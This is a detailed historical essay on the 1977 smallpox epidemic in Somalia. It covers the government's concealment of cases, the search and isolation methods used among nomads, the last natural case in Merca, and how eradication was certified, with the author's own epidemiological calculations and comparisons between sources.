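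Idris's reasoning depends on the fact that every smallpox patient caught the virus from another person. If none of the reported patients infected the young man, then someone unreported did. That person must also have caught it from someone, and may have infected others. In the 79 days since the young man fell ill, another branch of the same chain could have gone through four more rounds of infection, with successive cases about 17 days apart.

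The same argument could have been grounds for alarm earlier. By Hanson's count, investigators never found the source of 13 of the 39 official cases in Mogadishu. WHO's staff noticed these gaps but could explain them by the supposed outbreak in Ethiopia. The Kenyan patient was harder to explain that way because he had come from Mogadishu. The hidden patients there are an obvious possible source of his infection, though nobody has established a link.

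### March 1977

Soon after the Nairobi meeting, Deria told WHO's advisers of two cases in Bakool Region, near the Ethiopian border, the first that Somalia had officially reported outside Mogadishu. Local people said that the first patient had been in an Ethiopian village two weeks earlier. Ethiopian staff investigated and again found no sign of smallpox there. Other cases followed much further south. By mid-April the programme knew of 29 cases, and by the end of the month it had recorded 157 in more than 40 outbreaks. Villagers also began to talk about outbreaks from 1976.

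The health ministry had told everyone to report cases, but many people kept hiding them. Abdul Gadir El Sid, the Sudanese sanitarian who later traced the Mandeelo group, visited a village where he saw fresh-looking pockmarks on several faces. The villagers all denied that there had been any smallpox. He took the wheel from his driver and deliberately drove the car into deep mud. A large crowd came to help free it, and four of the people had active smallpox.

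In May the government stopped concealing the epidemic and publicised it. The UN's disaster relief office had offered to appeal to donors if Somalia formally declared a disaster beyond its means. WHO telexed the government about the offer on 16 May, and Somalia made the declaration two days later. Admitting to cases the previous autumn had brought Somalia embarrassment and a dispute over money, but now it had to admit to them to get funding. The emergency programme that followed ended the epidemic within months.

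### What concealment cost

The Harvard Crimson's *WHO Is Fundraising* reports that in May 1977 WHO asked its member states for at least $4 million to deal with smallpox in Somalia, more than ten times the cost of the search it had proposed the previous November.

Henderson concludes that suppressing the reports let a local problem become a major epidemic. The timing makes this plausible. The last case came 141 days after the emergency programme began, so an equally strong effort begun on 27 September 1976, the day the laboratory results arrived, would have reached the same point in mid-February, before the rains dispersed the herders.

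Nobody would have sent thousands of workers and an airlift to Somalia for five known patients. Full reporting would have revealed hundreds more and strengthened the case for help, though perhaps not on that scale. Concealment also did not create the conditions for the epidemic. The southern nomads already had little immunity, and cases do not appear to have been very numerous in January and February 1977, before the March rains. Honest reports would have given the campaign another six months, though it might not have used them well.

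The long search in Ethiopia was another cost, although the country needed a thorough search anyway.

Other accounts support parts of this history but provide little independent check on it. Jason Weisfeld, an American epidemiologist who began work in Somalia in May 1977, recalled in CDC Connects' *Smallpox Eradication* (2007) that the national authorities had tried to conceal active transmission before his group arrived. He did not witness this himself, and he too worked in the WHO campaign. Hanson repeats the official figure of 39 cases in Mogadishu and does not mention concealment. The Somali epidemiologist Mohamed Shire does not mention it either in *From smallpox to polio, a life spent pursuing eradication*, where he remembers vaccinating at night, when everyone would be at home, and his pride in the result. These omissions do not contradict Henderson, but the detailed story still depends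 on his chapter, and he was a party to the dispute.

Nobody could establish when or where smallpox became endemic in Somalia again. Sizeable outbreaks may have occurred early in 1976, but WHO's information about them was second-hand. It is also unclear who decided to hide the cases and how far up the government the decision went. The official statistics never included the unreported patients. WHO's 1988 table of smallpox in Somalia still lists 39 cases for 1976, five imported at the start of the year and 34 that the Mogadishu hospital chose to report.

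## Finding and isolating cases among nomads

When the Somali government declared the epidemic a disaster on 18 May 1977, its smallpox programme had 19 vehicles, 11 of them more than five years old. Heavy rain had washed away roads in the infected south. Nomad camps there averaged 30 to 40 people and were hard to see in the high thorn scrub. Fewer than a quarter of the camps stayed in one place for more than a week.

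### An airlift and 3,000 staff

The UN's disaster relief office appealed to donors on 27 May. Within a week, five governments and the League of Red Cross Societies had given about $400,000 in money and goods. Delegates at WHO's annual assembly had a particular reason to hurry, because the autumn pilgrimage to Mecca would bring together Muslims from Asia and Africa, and a pilgrim with variola minor might feel well enough to travel.

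Vehicles ordered from the factory would have taken at least a year to arrive, and the two airlines that normally served Somalia had stopped carrying freight there for fear of war. WHO and the relief office therefore took 16 vehicles from emergency stocks. Canada, Sweden and Britain flew the vehicles, tents, tyres, spare parts and radios to Mogadishu on four flights between 4 and 14 June. Five American epidemiologists landed on 8 June and three French teams the next day. By mid-June the programme had 52 vehicles, 23 epidemiologists working for WHO and more than 3,000 national staff, mostly local recruits.

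*Somalia and Djibouti* puts the last case "only 141 days" after the declaration of the emergency. But the emergency was declared on 18 May and the last case occurred on 26 October, 161 days later. Counting back 141 days from the last case gives 7 June, in the middle of the airlift, which is a reasonable date for the start of the full programme.

Some of the build-up came before the airlift. Field staff rose from 381 in April to 1,694 in May. Zdenek Jezek and Bohumir Kříž, a Czechoslovak epidemiologist, arrived on 10 May. Jezek led WHO's team, and Kříž took charge in Bay, the worst-affected region. On 21 May the government agreed to a plan for the ten southern regions. It trained 16 health assistants as regional epidemiologists and opened an office in every affected district. Regional party secretaries mobilised party workers. The health minister attended the monthly meetings of all senior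 staff, and Arita flew in from Geneva for them.

The Somali government let the teams travel anywhere and gave them enough petrol, but it would not let them use their radios because its army was about to invade the Ogaden, so headquarters had trouble keeping in touch with the teams in the bush. Teams had to carry tents, food and drinking water, and nobody travelled alone. Each night they built a thorn barricade around their camp to keep out wild animals.

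The vehicles were hard to keep running. Rodney Hatfield, a WHO administrator who had done the same work in India and Bangladesh, found spare parts for WHO programmes in the Mogadishu customs office, where some had been lying for three years. He ordered heavy truck tyres because thorns punctured so many ordinary ones. The labour and parts needed to keep a vehicle running for 100,000 kilometres cost nearly as much as the vehicle itself.

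### Looking for camps that moved

The plan called for a complete search twice a month in the worst areas, once a month where there were few cases, and every other month where there seemed to be none. In villages and towns, one searcher could show the smallpox recognition card at 50 to 100 houses a day. The nomads were much harder to cover, and the staff tried several methods.

At first, a literate health worker from the region and a nomad who knew the ground were assigned to search each area of 10 to 15 square kilometres. To find camps, they asked in nearby villages, watched for smoke from morning camp-fires and followed fresh animal droppings. But even local nomads had trouble finding camps in the scrub, and a supervisor could not easily tell whether a pair that reported nothing had searched properly.

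Under the "drop and move" method, a vehicle left two searchers beside a road. They walked 50 to 150 kilometres across the desert to a known landmark and questioned every group they met. At the expected pace of 15 to 20 kilometres a day, the walk took three to ten days. Searchers who reached the landmark had at least crossed their area, but supervising them on the way was almost as hard as before, and they could easily miss a camp a few kilometres to one side.

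Once there were more staff, the programme developed the "criss-cross" search. Several teams spent three to five days walking between landmarks, usually villages, on routes that crossed. Two or more teams visited each landmark on different days, so each could check whether the others had been there. A second visit also gave the searchers another chance to find a camp that had just arrived. However, this method took more people to cover the same ground.

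Kříž noticed that the best source of information depended on how the nomads lived. Where they stayed for long periods, village headmen and shopkeepers could usually tell a searcher where they were, because even small patches of bush had their own names. Areas that nomads used only in the dry season had few settled people to ask. If there were few water-holes, a well-motivated guard at one could watch for patients among the people who came to drink, but guards were of little use in regions with many. Markets had worked very well in the Ethiopian highlands but were disappointing here, because often only the nomad women went to them, and they usually avoided giving information.

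To keep track of the groups they had visited, searchers gave each headman a small card with the place and date. The headmen accepted these readily, and the programme later had a more durable version made. If a supervisor met a group without a card, the search had probably missed it. But a card showed only that someone had met the headman, not whether the searcher had examined anyone. Families also often moved between groups.

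### Camel herders in Gedo

Stefan Hanson arrived in July and went to Gedo, a region bordering Ethiopia and Kenya that had few roads and no map. Hanson recalls that, to make one, the staff gathered a few camel herders, who knew the name of every large tree, rock and hill. The herders also knew the direction from one landmark to another and how long the walk took. From this, the staff could draw a rough map, assign areas to searchers and see which places nobody had visited.

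Hanson's Somali counterpart had hired mostly young, literate women as searchers. Hanson thought they could fill in forms but could not go into the bush in their long dresses. When the counterpart went to Mogadishu to have a vehicle repaired, Hanson replaced the women with young camel herders who could not read. The herders used a simplified form to tick off each place they visited, and they easily learned to vaccinate.

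This is Hanson's version of events, and he gives no figures for what the women had found. They might have done well in the markets, where nomad women were reluctant to talk. But most of the remaining outbreaks were in the bush, where the herders' knowledge of the land and of other nomads was more useful than literacy.

Hanson chose the new searchers together with the doctor at the hospital in Garbahaarey, the regional capital. Some time later he had to leave the regional guest house, and nobody told him why. Weeks afterwards his driver explained that the doctor had picked people mainly from his own clan and left out others, including the regional commissioner's. Hanson needed the regional authorities' approval for all his plans, and he had unknowingly offended the most important of them. The war made recruitment harder still, because the government eventually mobilised all the young men and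 the programme could no longer use them as searchers.

Every suspected case also needed a visit from someone who could recognise smallpox. Hanson and his guides walked at night to avoid the heat, while an experienced herder in front swept snakes off the path with a stick. They once walked 11 hours to see some children with a rash that turned out to be chickenpox.

Mistaking smallpox for chickenpox was more dangerous than the reverse. On 20 September Hanson's team found smallpox in two settlements near the town of Baardheere, and in a third two days later. The disease had also spread to two more settlements. Hanson's predecessor had already visited the villages and diagnosed chickenpox, but smallpox had been spreading there since at least early August. These outbreaks produced the last 18 cases in Gedo. Laboratory tests might have prevented the error, but better searching would not have, since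 the programme had already found the villages. According to Khan and colleagues, from August the programme required specimens from suspected cases of both smallpox and chickenpox, particularly in unvaccinated people.

### A reward worth a young camel

The programme paid a reward of 200 Somali shillings, about $32, for news of an outbreak it did not know about. In many areas, people seeking the reward reported two-thirds of the outbreaks, and search teams and government officials found the rest. Hanson writes that herders in Gedo who received the money bought a young camel.

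Under the rules Khan and colleagues describe, an informant was paid only if they reported the first case found in an outbreak within six weeks of the rash and a laboratory confirmed it. The health worker who verified the case received another 200 shillings. Only 265 specimens tested positive in 1977, a year with 947 outbreaks, so if staff paid most of the people who reported outbreaks, they can't have applied the laboratory rule consistently.

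Foster had learned in Bangladesh why it made sense to pay the health worker as well. In *Stanley Foster* (2006), an interview for Global Health Chronicles, he recalls that about six months after he introduced a reward there, only 35% of the public had heard of it. Health workers were keeping it quiet because they did not want others to claim the money. After he began paying both, 80% of the country knew within four or five months.

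In Somalia, surveys in late August found that 77% of settled people and 70% of nomads knew of the reward. The surveys included only nomads whom staff could find, so the figure for nomads is probably too high. Khan and colleagues write that the reward scheme had less effect among highly mobile groups. A herder might know about the reward and still be days away from anyone who could take a report.

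Rewards can also produce false reports, and an epidemiologist might have to walk for two nights to check each one. But the rewards were cheap. Paying both rewards for all 947 outbreaks would have cost about $61,000, less than 3% of what WHO spent on smallpox in Somalia that year.

### Whether to vaccinate during the search

Somali and WHO staff disagreed about whether searchers should vaccinate everyone they met. Few nomads were protected, and a team that found a camp might not find it again. If teams vaccinated only around known cases, a hidden outbreak could still infect many people when it reached the next camp.

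The objection to vaccinating during searches was that it could make cases harder to find. Most nomads accepted vaccination readily, but in some areas they fled into the bush when the teams approached, so nobody could examine them for smallpox. In those areas the programme stopped vaccinating except at outbreaks, and for a time the practice varied from area to area. The programme's leaders eventually decided to vaccinate wherever teams searched, because nomad groups were so hard to find and keep under observation.

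Surveys of vaccination scars in the south then found coverage of at least 70% by August and 90% by September. The programme recorded enough vaccinations to make this possible. The most heavily populated part of the south had about 1.5 million people, roughly half of them nomads. Raising protection among 750,000 nomads from 15% to 90% would take about 560,000 successful vaccinations, and the programme recorded 995,000 in the whole country in 1977. That leaves room for some, but not many, repeat vaccinations and vaccinations of settled people. The surveys may have overstated coverage if they missed the same camps as the vaccinators.

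### Distant camps or a thorn enclosure

The other dispute was about where to keep patients. Somalis had traditionally isolated people with smallpox in camps, some 100 kilometres from the patient's home. A camp kept patients away from their families and neighbours, and a few guards could watch many patients. It also stayed in place when the nomads moved on.

In practice the camps often spread the disease. Early in the emergency, few camps had adequate food or shelter, and patients with a mild illness walked out before they had recovered. Staff did not always vaccinate the relatives who came with patients. Some people in the camps had other skin infections, so a family that brought a child with chickenpox could go home with smallpox. Adults, especially nomads, also objected to being sent so far away. Families hid patients from the searchers to keep them out of the camps, which undermined the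 search.

In Asia, the programme had isolated patients at home with guards at the door. This was difficult with nomads, who moved every week or two and customarily visited the sick. Home isolation had sometimes failed in Asia too. Foster recalls that Sabour, a Bangladeshi team leader, had posted guards at both doors of every patient's house, but 11 of his 16 outbreaks were still producing cases after two weeks. Sabour discovered that families were leaving relatives off the list of visitors because they didn't think of them as visitors. In a nomad camp of three or four families, nearly every visitor might be a relative.

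Foster and Abdullahi Deria, the head of the Somali programme, studied what nomads would accept and settled on the haro, a circular thorn-bush enclosure where herders kept their animals at night. A haro for patients was 10 to 20 metres across, stood away from the camp and contained a simple shelter and a latrine. WHO paid the patient 5 shillings (80 cents) a day to stay inside. It paid two to four members of the group the same amount to build the enclosure, bring food and water, keep visitors out and vaccinate everyone in the camp. When the group moved on, a surveillance agent went with it to look for new cases and make sure anyone the group met was vaccinated.

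The haro removed most of the reasons for hiding a patient, but it depended on people guarding their own relatives. Vaccinating the whole camp reduced the harm if the guards let someone in. Payments for one patient and three guards came to 20 shillings a day, or about $67 over three weeks. Most areas adopted the haro. Hanson isolated the last patients in Gedo in similar huts, with guards and daily pay, and transmission there stopped.

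Some areas kept their camps but improved conditions and guarding. Patients cooperated more readily when promised new clothes on leaving. The staff could then burn the old ones, which might carry the virus, and people who saw the new clothes became more willing to use the camps.

### The epidemic month by month

The programme recorded 3,229 cases in 947 outbreaks in 1977. Two-thirds of the cases were in the neighbouring regions of Bay and Bakool. The north had just one outbreak, which came from the south. Nomads accounted for 570 of the 843 outbreaks for which this information survives, and their share rose from April to July.

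| 1977 | Field staff | Cases reported | Cases per 100 staff | Outbreaks that began | With only one case | First and last case within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 138 (March) | 8 | – | 93 | 10% | 19% |
| April | 381 | 157 | 41 | 132 | 33% | 48% |
| May | 1,694 | 636 | 38 | 277 | 32% | 54% |
| June | 3,301 | 1,388 | 42 | 272 | 46% | 76% |
| July | 2,567 | 672 | 26 | 128 | 60% | 81% |
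| August | 2,551 | 220 | 9 | 34 | 56% | 76% |
| September | 2,081 | 118 | 6 | 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| October | 1,676 | 27 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The counts of staff, cases and outbreaks come from *Somalia and Djibouti*, and the percentages and rates are calculated from them. Cases appear under the month the programme reported them, and outbreaks under the month the first patient fell ill. Another three cases reported in November had begun in October.

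These are mostly clinical diagnoses. Even if every positive specimen came from a different patient, laboratories confirmed at most 8% of the cases. Staff corrected some errors, and one entry in the handwritten case list is crossed out and marked "not smallpox". But the mistake near Baardheere shows that some smallpox was also recorded as chickenpox.

### Why the cases rose and fell

Much of the rise in reported cases came from better searching. From April to June, reported cases and field staff both increased ninefold, so cases per 100 staff stayed at about 40. News of the reward was spreading in the same months. Finding more smallpox also led the government and WHO to hire more staff, but the reported curve still makes the epidemic look more sudden than it was.

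The first attempts to date the peak were unreliable for the same reason. CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (1977) for 22 July listed 1,567 cases so far, based on WHO data. Onset dates were available for only 418, and these peaked in April. The bulletin warned that nobody could confirm the peak until surveillance teams were fully active. In the final data, about equal numbers of outbreaks began in May and June, and reported cases peaked in June. Hanson puts the peak in mid-July, which does not fit WHO's monthly figures.

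Less searching cannot explain the fall. In August the programme had 23% fewer field staff than in June but reported 84% fewer cases.

The rains are a more plausible influence. They began in March, when the herders started to move and meet more often, and ended in June, when the number of new outbreaks stopped rising. Dry weather also made the roads usable again. The airlift and most of the staff arrived in June as well, which makes the causes hard to separate. But heavy rain returned around the end of September, when 29 villages were still listed as infected, and no second wave followed. If the dry season had been the main reason for the decline, smallpox should have spread again.

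A shortage of susceptible people does not explain the decline across the region as a whole either, although it could have ended an outbreak within a single camp. New outbreaks doubled between April and May. If successive cases were about 17 days apart, each patient infected about 1.5 others on average. For that average to drop below one through infection alone, the share of people still susceptible had to fall by a third, from about 85% to 57%, which means 28% of the population had to be infected. Even in the worst-affected area, recorded cases amounted to only 4% of the population, so the programme would have had to miss six cases out of seven while thousands of people were searching.

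Vaccination could have lowered the number of susceptible people much faster. By the same calculation, new outbreaks would stop increasing once about 43% of people were protected. Coverage among nomads was between 10 and 20% when the epidemic began and at least 70% by August, so it probably passed 43% in June or July. New outbreaks halved between June and July, and vaccination alone would have needed to protect about 63% of people to cause that. Coverage could have reached that level in time if the scar surveys were accurate and most of the vaccinations came early in the summer. The estimate is rough, because better searching exaggerated the growth between April and May and herders did not mix evenly.

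Isolating patients and vaccinating the people around them probably also did much to reduce transmission. Outbreaks with ten or more cases fell from 22% of those that began before April to 3% of those that began in June, while single-case outbreaks became far more common. Part of this change has other explanations, since the early searches would have missed many small outbreaks, and camps have fewer people to infect than villages. But teams also began finding outbreaks sooner after the first case, while there were still people to protect. There was no comparison area without vaccination or isolation, and the effects of the two measures can't be fully separated.

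The figures are least reliable for the last weeks, when rain kept vehicles off the roads and the teams searched on foot or with camels and donkeys. Late in the year, WHO reported in a bulletin reprinted by CDC that it still needed to restore complete searches to be sure of finding every source of infection. Malaria Matters, a health blog, quotes CDC, which described delayed reports and "incomplete search coverage in certain areas". Between 1 and 23 October the teams found five more outbreaks in the south, three of them with a single case, and the last of these patients fell ill on 18 October.

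## The last case: Merca, October 1977

Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old hospital cook, was the last person to catch smallpox outside a laboratory. He lived and worked in Merca, a port of about 30,000 people in the Lower Shabelli region. Nearly all the other patients in recent months had been herders in small, isolated groups. But Lower Shabelli had more cases than any other region in both September and October, and its smallpox staff were taking patients to an isolation camp just outside the town.

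Abdullahi Deria, the head of Somalia's programme, published the most reliable account of the case in a 1980 paper. His co-authors included Jason Weisfeld and Karl Markvart, the two epidemiologists who ran the response in Merca. *Somalia and Djibouti* draws on this paper, which many later accounts contradict.

### From a car ride to a rash

On 12 October a vehicle set out for the camp with two children from a nomad group about 90 kilometres away in which the programme already knew of an outbreak. It reached Merca at night, and the driver stopped at the hospital to ask the way. Maalin offered to come along to the smallpox office, about 100 metres further on. One of the children, a six-year-old girl, was severely ill and died two days later, the last person to die of naturally acquired smallpox.

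Weisfeld said in the CDC Connects interview that Maalin spent at most five minutes with the children, in a Land Cruiser with the windows shut and the air conditioning running.

| Date | Maalin's illness | Where he was and whom he met |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Fever | Went home, 200 metres from the hospital, in a crowded part of town |
| 23–24 October | Fever | At home, where friends, neighbours and colleagues visited him |
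| 25 October | Hospital staff suspected malaria | Entered hospital, walked around freely and went out to collect his pay |
| 26 October | Rash in the evening, which staff took for chickenpox | In hospital, with many visitors |
| 27 October | Still unwell | Discharged; more visitors at home |
| 29 October | Began to suspect smallpox | At home; did not tell the authorities |
| 30 October | Smallpox staff made the correct diagnosis | Isolation camp |

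His fever began 10 days after the ride and his rash 14 days after, which is typical of smallpox. *Disease victim urges Somali children to gulp down vaccine* (Hassan 2002), based on an Associated Press interview 25 years later, reports that he fell ill about a month after taking the children to quarantine. That would be too long, since Khan and colleagues give 19 days as the upper limit for incubation. The official date of the last case, 26 October, is the day the rash appeared. CDC Connects calls it the date of diagnosis, but the diagnosis that day was chickenpox.

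Maalin kept quiet on 29 October because he feared the isolation camp, as many nomads did. He told Hassan that he had gone to a traditional healer, who rubbed her spit on his body. The next day a male nurse from the hospital reported him, possibly for the reward of 200 shillings.

### An arm that nobody checked

Henderson (2009), in *Smallpox*, calls the case a classic example of "omissions and mistakes in program operations". The most basic mistake concerned vaccination, as Maalin had no immunity even though he had worked as a temporary vaccinator for the smallpox programme and his hospital was supposed to vaccinate all its employees.

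Accounts differ on why Maalin was unprotected. Henderson writes that nobody had ever vaccinated him, while Weisfeld says he had received the vaccine but it must have failed. Maalin's own explanation probably accounts for the disagreement. He told Hassan that he couldn't bear the thought of the needle, so he rolled up his sleeve and pretended to have had the injection already. His colleagues would then have believed he was vaccinated. By 2002 he was promoting vaccines and had a reason to tell a story with a moral, but the admission did him no credit, and he repeated it for years.

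In either case, checking Maalin's arm for a scar would have shown that he was unprotected. The programme had made the same mistake with Somalia's nomads on a much larger scale. Six of the hospital employees Maalin met while he was ill also had no vaccination scar.

The belief that he was vaccinated also delayed the diagnosis because, according to Weisfeld, it led the hospital staff to assume that his rash was chickenpox. They sent him home from a ward where he had been mixing with other patients, just as he was becoming most infectious. Even smallpox workers had made the same error near Baardheere a few weeks earlier, but this hospital was in a region with active smallpox and had helped two patients find the isolation camp two weeks before.

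The programme also had ten days to find him between the car ride and the fever. Staff contained the outbreak in the nomad group by 18 October but did not list Maalin as a contact of the two children. They seem to have concentrated on the camp the children came from and overlooked the journey. The driver knew that someone from the hospital had ridden with them. Mahamud Shire, who later worked with Maalin, says in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Remembering Ali Maalin* (2018) that the driver asked Maalin whether he was vaccinated. Maalin supposedly replied, "Don't worry about that. Let's go." Shire's account is second-hand, but if it is right, the driver recognised the danger and accepted an evasive answer.

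If anyone had traced Maalin within three or four days of his exposure, vaccination might still have prevented the disease or made it milder. Staff who found him later could have checked his temperature every day and isolated him on 22 October, several days before he could infect many people.

If the staff had used a haro, as most areas did by then, the children would not have travelled 90 kilometres to the edge of a busy port.

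### Closing off a town

Weisfeld and Markvart moved to Merca immediately. The hospital stopped admitting patients, and police guarded it day and night. Everyone already inside had to stay, and the teams vaccinated all the patients and staff.

Each vaccination team in the town had two smallpox workers, a policeman and a local political leader. The teams first listed by name and vaccinated everyone in the 50 houses around Maalin's home, then went on to all 792 houses in his ward. Other staff set up checkpoints on the road into Merca and on three footpaths. They stopped everyone entering or leaving, recorded their vaccination status in a logbook and vaccinated those who needed it. Weisfeld recalls that vaccination also continued at night. The programme held public meetings to explain the danger and advertise the reward.

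Between 31 October and 14 November the teams gave 54,777 vaccinations, about 3,650 a day. The total is nearly twice the population of Merca. It must include many travellers and people from the surrounding area, and probably some people whom the teams vaccinated twice, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the town they reached.

Weisfeld's main task was to find the people Maalin had met. He got to know Maalin in the isolation camp and gradually drew the names out of him. *Somalia and Djibouti* reports that 91 people had met Maalin face to face.

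| People who met Maalin face to face | Number |
|---|---|
| Successfully vaccinated in the previous three years | 58 |
| Successfully vaccinated earlier | 21 |
| No vaccination scar | 12 |

The 12 people without a scar were the six hospital employees, five patients or visitors, and one friend. The teams reached nearly all 91 contacts within 24 hours, although some lived as far as 120 kilometres away. They vaccinated the contacts and took their temperatures every day for 18 days. Five people developed a fever and had to stay isolated at home, but none of them got a rash. Another 70 people had been in the hospital at the same time as Maalin but didn't remember seeing him. All had been vaccinated before, and none developed a fever.

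The published totals of contacts differ. Weisfeld remembers 161, the sum of the 91 and the 70. A WHO report from the time, reprinted by CDC, gives 211, perhaps because it includes relatives. Weisfeld says that his team, on motorcycles, checked the contacts every two days for six weeks. The daily temperature checks may have been the first part of this longer follow-up.

Staff searched the whole town every week for six weeks and Lower Shabelli house by house every month for five months. They found no more smallpox. The programme took Merca off its list of pending outbreaks on 29 December, when a national search was complete.

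Nobody in Merca could be sure that this was the last outbreak. Hanson still had five pending outbreaks in Gedo at the end of November. The programme also reported two patients from Gedo that month who had fallen ill before 27 October, perhaps only days before Maalin. Weisfeld recalls that some of the staff feared smallpox was still spreading in parts of Ethiopia that nobody could reach. Two more years of searching found no smallpox.

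### Why nobody else fell ill

The hospital sent Maalin home with a diagnosis of chickenpox, and visitors kept coming. He had contact with tens of people, possibly hundreds according to *Somalia and Djibouti*. Popular accounts nevertheless credit Maalin or the hospital with preventing further cases. WVTF's *Last Person To Get Smallpox Dedicated His Life To Ending Polio*, an NPR obituary, says that he "was careful not to spread the disease to anyone". The Global Polio Eradication Initiative attributes the absence of further cases mainly to the hospital, which it says told him to stay at home once it found out that he was sick.

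The containment work came too late to keep Maalin away from other people. He was hardly infectious before the rash, so the visits before 25 October carried little risk, but he then spent about four days among other people, first in hospital and then at home. From 31 October the teams could vaccinate people he had just exposed, early enough to protect some of them, and prevent anyone he had infected from passing the virus on.

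Earlier vaccination probably did more to protect his contacts. Only 12 of the 91, or 13%, had no scar, whereas about 85% of the southern nomads had been susceptible in the spring, when each patient infected roughly 1.5 others. If Maalin had mixed with others as much as a typical herder did, the expected number of infections among people like his known contacts would be

1.5 × 13/85 ≈ 0.23.

Under the Poisson model used earlier for nomad camps, the probability of infecting nobody is then e^(−0.23), or 79%. A popular man in a crowded town presumably met more people than a herder, and with three times as many contacts, the probability falls to 50%. If those contacts had been as poorly protected as the nomads, it would have been about 1%.

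These figures are probably too optimistic, because the teams could identify only some of the people Maalin met. The hospital's staff and patients, who were easy to trace, may have been better vaccinated than the rest of the town. The best estimate for settled Somalis in general is that 60 to 80% were protected. If the same was true of Maalin's contacts, and he had three times as many as a herder, his chance of infecting nobody was between 12 and 35%. The healer may have been among the people the teams missed. She does not fit any of the categories of people without a scar, so either she had a scar or she was not on the list.

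Luck played a part, but the outcome was not extraordinary. From July onwards, 102 of Somalia's 172 new outbreaks, or 59%, ended with the first patient, but most of those patients had far fewer visitors than Maalin, and search teams often began watching them sooner. Maalin had caught smallpox after five minutes in a car with a sick girl, yet he apparently infected none of the people who visited him over a period of days. The girl was much sicker than he ever became and may have been shedding more virus, but chance alone could also explain the difference.

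He infected no one, so the teams in Merca had no second round of cases to stop. If he had infected someone, that person's rash would most likely have appeared between 7 and 17 November. By then the teams had vaccinated most of the people nearby and were searching the town every week, so they would probably have found the patient quickly and had few susceptible people left to protect.

### Maalin's later work

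Maalin recovered and stayed in the Merca area, where Weisfeld found him in the mid-1990s selling medicines in a roadside town. He later joined the campaign against polio. WVTF dates this to 2004, but Hassan describes him as already working on the campaign with WHO and UNICEF in December 2002. He organised volunteers and went from door to door. When parents or militia leaders distrusted the vaccine, he told them how he had avoided the smallpox injection and then caught the disease.

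Polio returned to Somalia in the spring of 2013, and Maalin went back to organising vaccinations in an area where militias controlled access. He developed a fever on the second day of the campaign but kept working. He died on 22 July 2013, aged 59, of what the hospital diagnosed as malaria.

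## Proving that smallpox was gone

By the end of 1977 there were no known smallpox patients anywhere in the world. WHO's staff had twice before thought they were at or near that point. *Somalia and Djibouti* recounts that the first time, Somalia reported cases seven weeks after the last outbreak in Ethiopia. The second time, Mogadishu reported its last case in January 1977, but more outbreaks followed in March. This time WHO kept searching for two years before concluding that smallpox was gone.

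### The two-year rule

In 1971, a WHO expert committee set the standard for confirming that smallpox was gone. At least two years had to pass after the last known case, with surveillance active enough to have found any further case. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of *Smallpox and its Eradication*, the choice of two years was arbitrary, and the WHO meeting that first adopted it in 1967 hardly discussed it. The 1971 committee reasoned that countries with reasonable surveillance had found any remaining outbreaks within 12 months.

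Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria each discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped. WHO's two-year waiting period was about three times as long as the longest of these gaps. After eradication in India and Bangladesh, WHO's smallpox staff believed one year would be enough where searching continued, but they kept to two.

The rule covered natural spread between people. In August and September 1978 smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was working with the virus. The commission that later certified global eradication treated this outbreak like an importation, so the count did not restart.

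A long period without reported cases is evidence that smallpox is gone, because a hidden chain of infection would have to continue all that time. At about 17 days per generation, two years is 43 generations. Under the Poisson model used earlier for nomad camps, if each patient infects one other person on average, a chain has a 4% chance of lasting that long, and the chains that do last have about 23 patients at once by then. If each patient infects 0.8 people on average, the chance falls to about one in 45,000. At 1.5, the rate among southern Somali nomads in the spring of 1977, a chain that doesn't die out early becomes an obvious epidemic within months. So smallpox could stay hidden for two years only if each patient kept infecting about one other person on average, and even then there would probably be a fair number of patients.

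WHO's argument about remote places was weaker. *Smallpox and its Eradication* states that smallpox could not persist for long in thinly populated, inaccessible regions because it would run out of people to infect. Planners had relied on the same belief about the Ogaden before 1976, and it had proved wrong.

### Scars and scabs

In West Africa and much of Asia, survey teams looked for smallpox scars on children's faces. Variola major left permanent pockmarks on about 70% of survivors in Asia, so the age of the youngest scarred child showed roughly when the disease had last been present. This method was nearly useless for variola minor. A follow-up study in Somalia found five or more facial pockmarks on only 7% of patients a year after they recovered. At that rate, there was a 23% chance that an outbreak of 20 people would leave nobody with that many pockmarks.

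The programme looked for chickenpox because health workers often confused it with mild smallpox, and a search that found most of the chickenpox in a district would probably have found smallpox too. Staff investigated people with fever and a rash and sent scabs or fluid from many of them to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow. They gave priority to unvaccinated patients and to outbreaks in which someone had died.

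| Country | Specimens, 1978 | Specimens, 1979 | Total per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djibouti | 67 | 75 | about 470 |
| Ethiopia | 1,168 | 1,042 | 70 |
| Kenya | 126 | 1,473 | 99 |
| Somalia | 1,646 | 1,074 | 633 |

The specimen counts and populations come from *The Completion of Global Certification*. None of the 6,671 specimens contained smallpox virus. The laboratories could find the virus when it was present, since 265 of the 879 specimens from Somalia in 1977 were positive. They were less successful with chickenpox. Most specimens sent for testing came from chickenpox patients, but electron microscopy found herpesvirus particles, the sign of chickenpox, in only about a quarter of the Somali specimens from 1978 and 1979. The laboratories could also detect smallpox virus by growing it in chick embryos, where chickenpox virus did not grow.

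Somali staff investigated 31,199 cases of fever with a rash between January 1978 and September 1979 and sent specimens from fewer than one in ten. None of the 2,720 specimens showed smallpox. If staff had chosen the cases at random, this result would imply, with 95% confidence, that smallpox made up less than about 0.11% of all the cases, or fewer than 35 patients. The evidence is stronger than that because they chose the more suspicious cases. But specimens from accessible places could not show whether smallpox persisted where nobody collected any. Ethiopia had seven times Somalia's population and was much less accessible, yet it supplied fewer specimens.

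### Somalia's repeated searches

The Somali government controlled its whole territory and kept the staff and methods of the 1977 emergency in place. The programme opened a smallpox office in each of the 16 regions and 83 districts. The district offices reported suspected cases every week, and the regional offices passed the reports to Mogadishu. Teams searched the country six times in 1978 and two or three times in 1979, although the searches in the first three months of 1978 missed some districts.

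After each search, separate national teams checked the work by questioning people. In the third quarter of 1978, for example, they visited 36,529 settled households and interviewed 12,776 nomads. Among settled people, 78% had seen a searcher and 72% knew where to report a suspected case, compared with 73% and 64% of nomads. *The Completion of Global Certification* puts general awareness at over 70%, but in three of the four quarters for which it gives data, fewer than 70% of nomads knew where to report.

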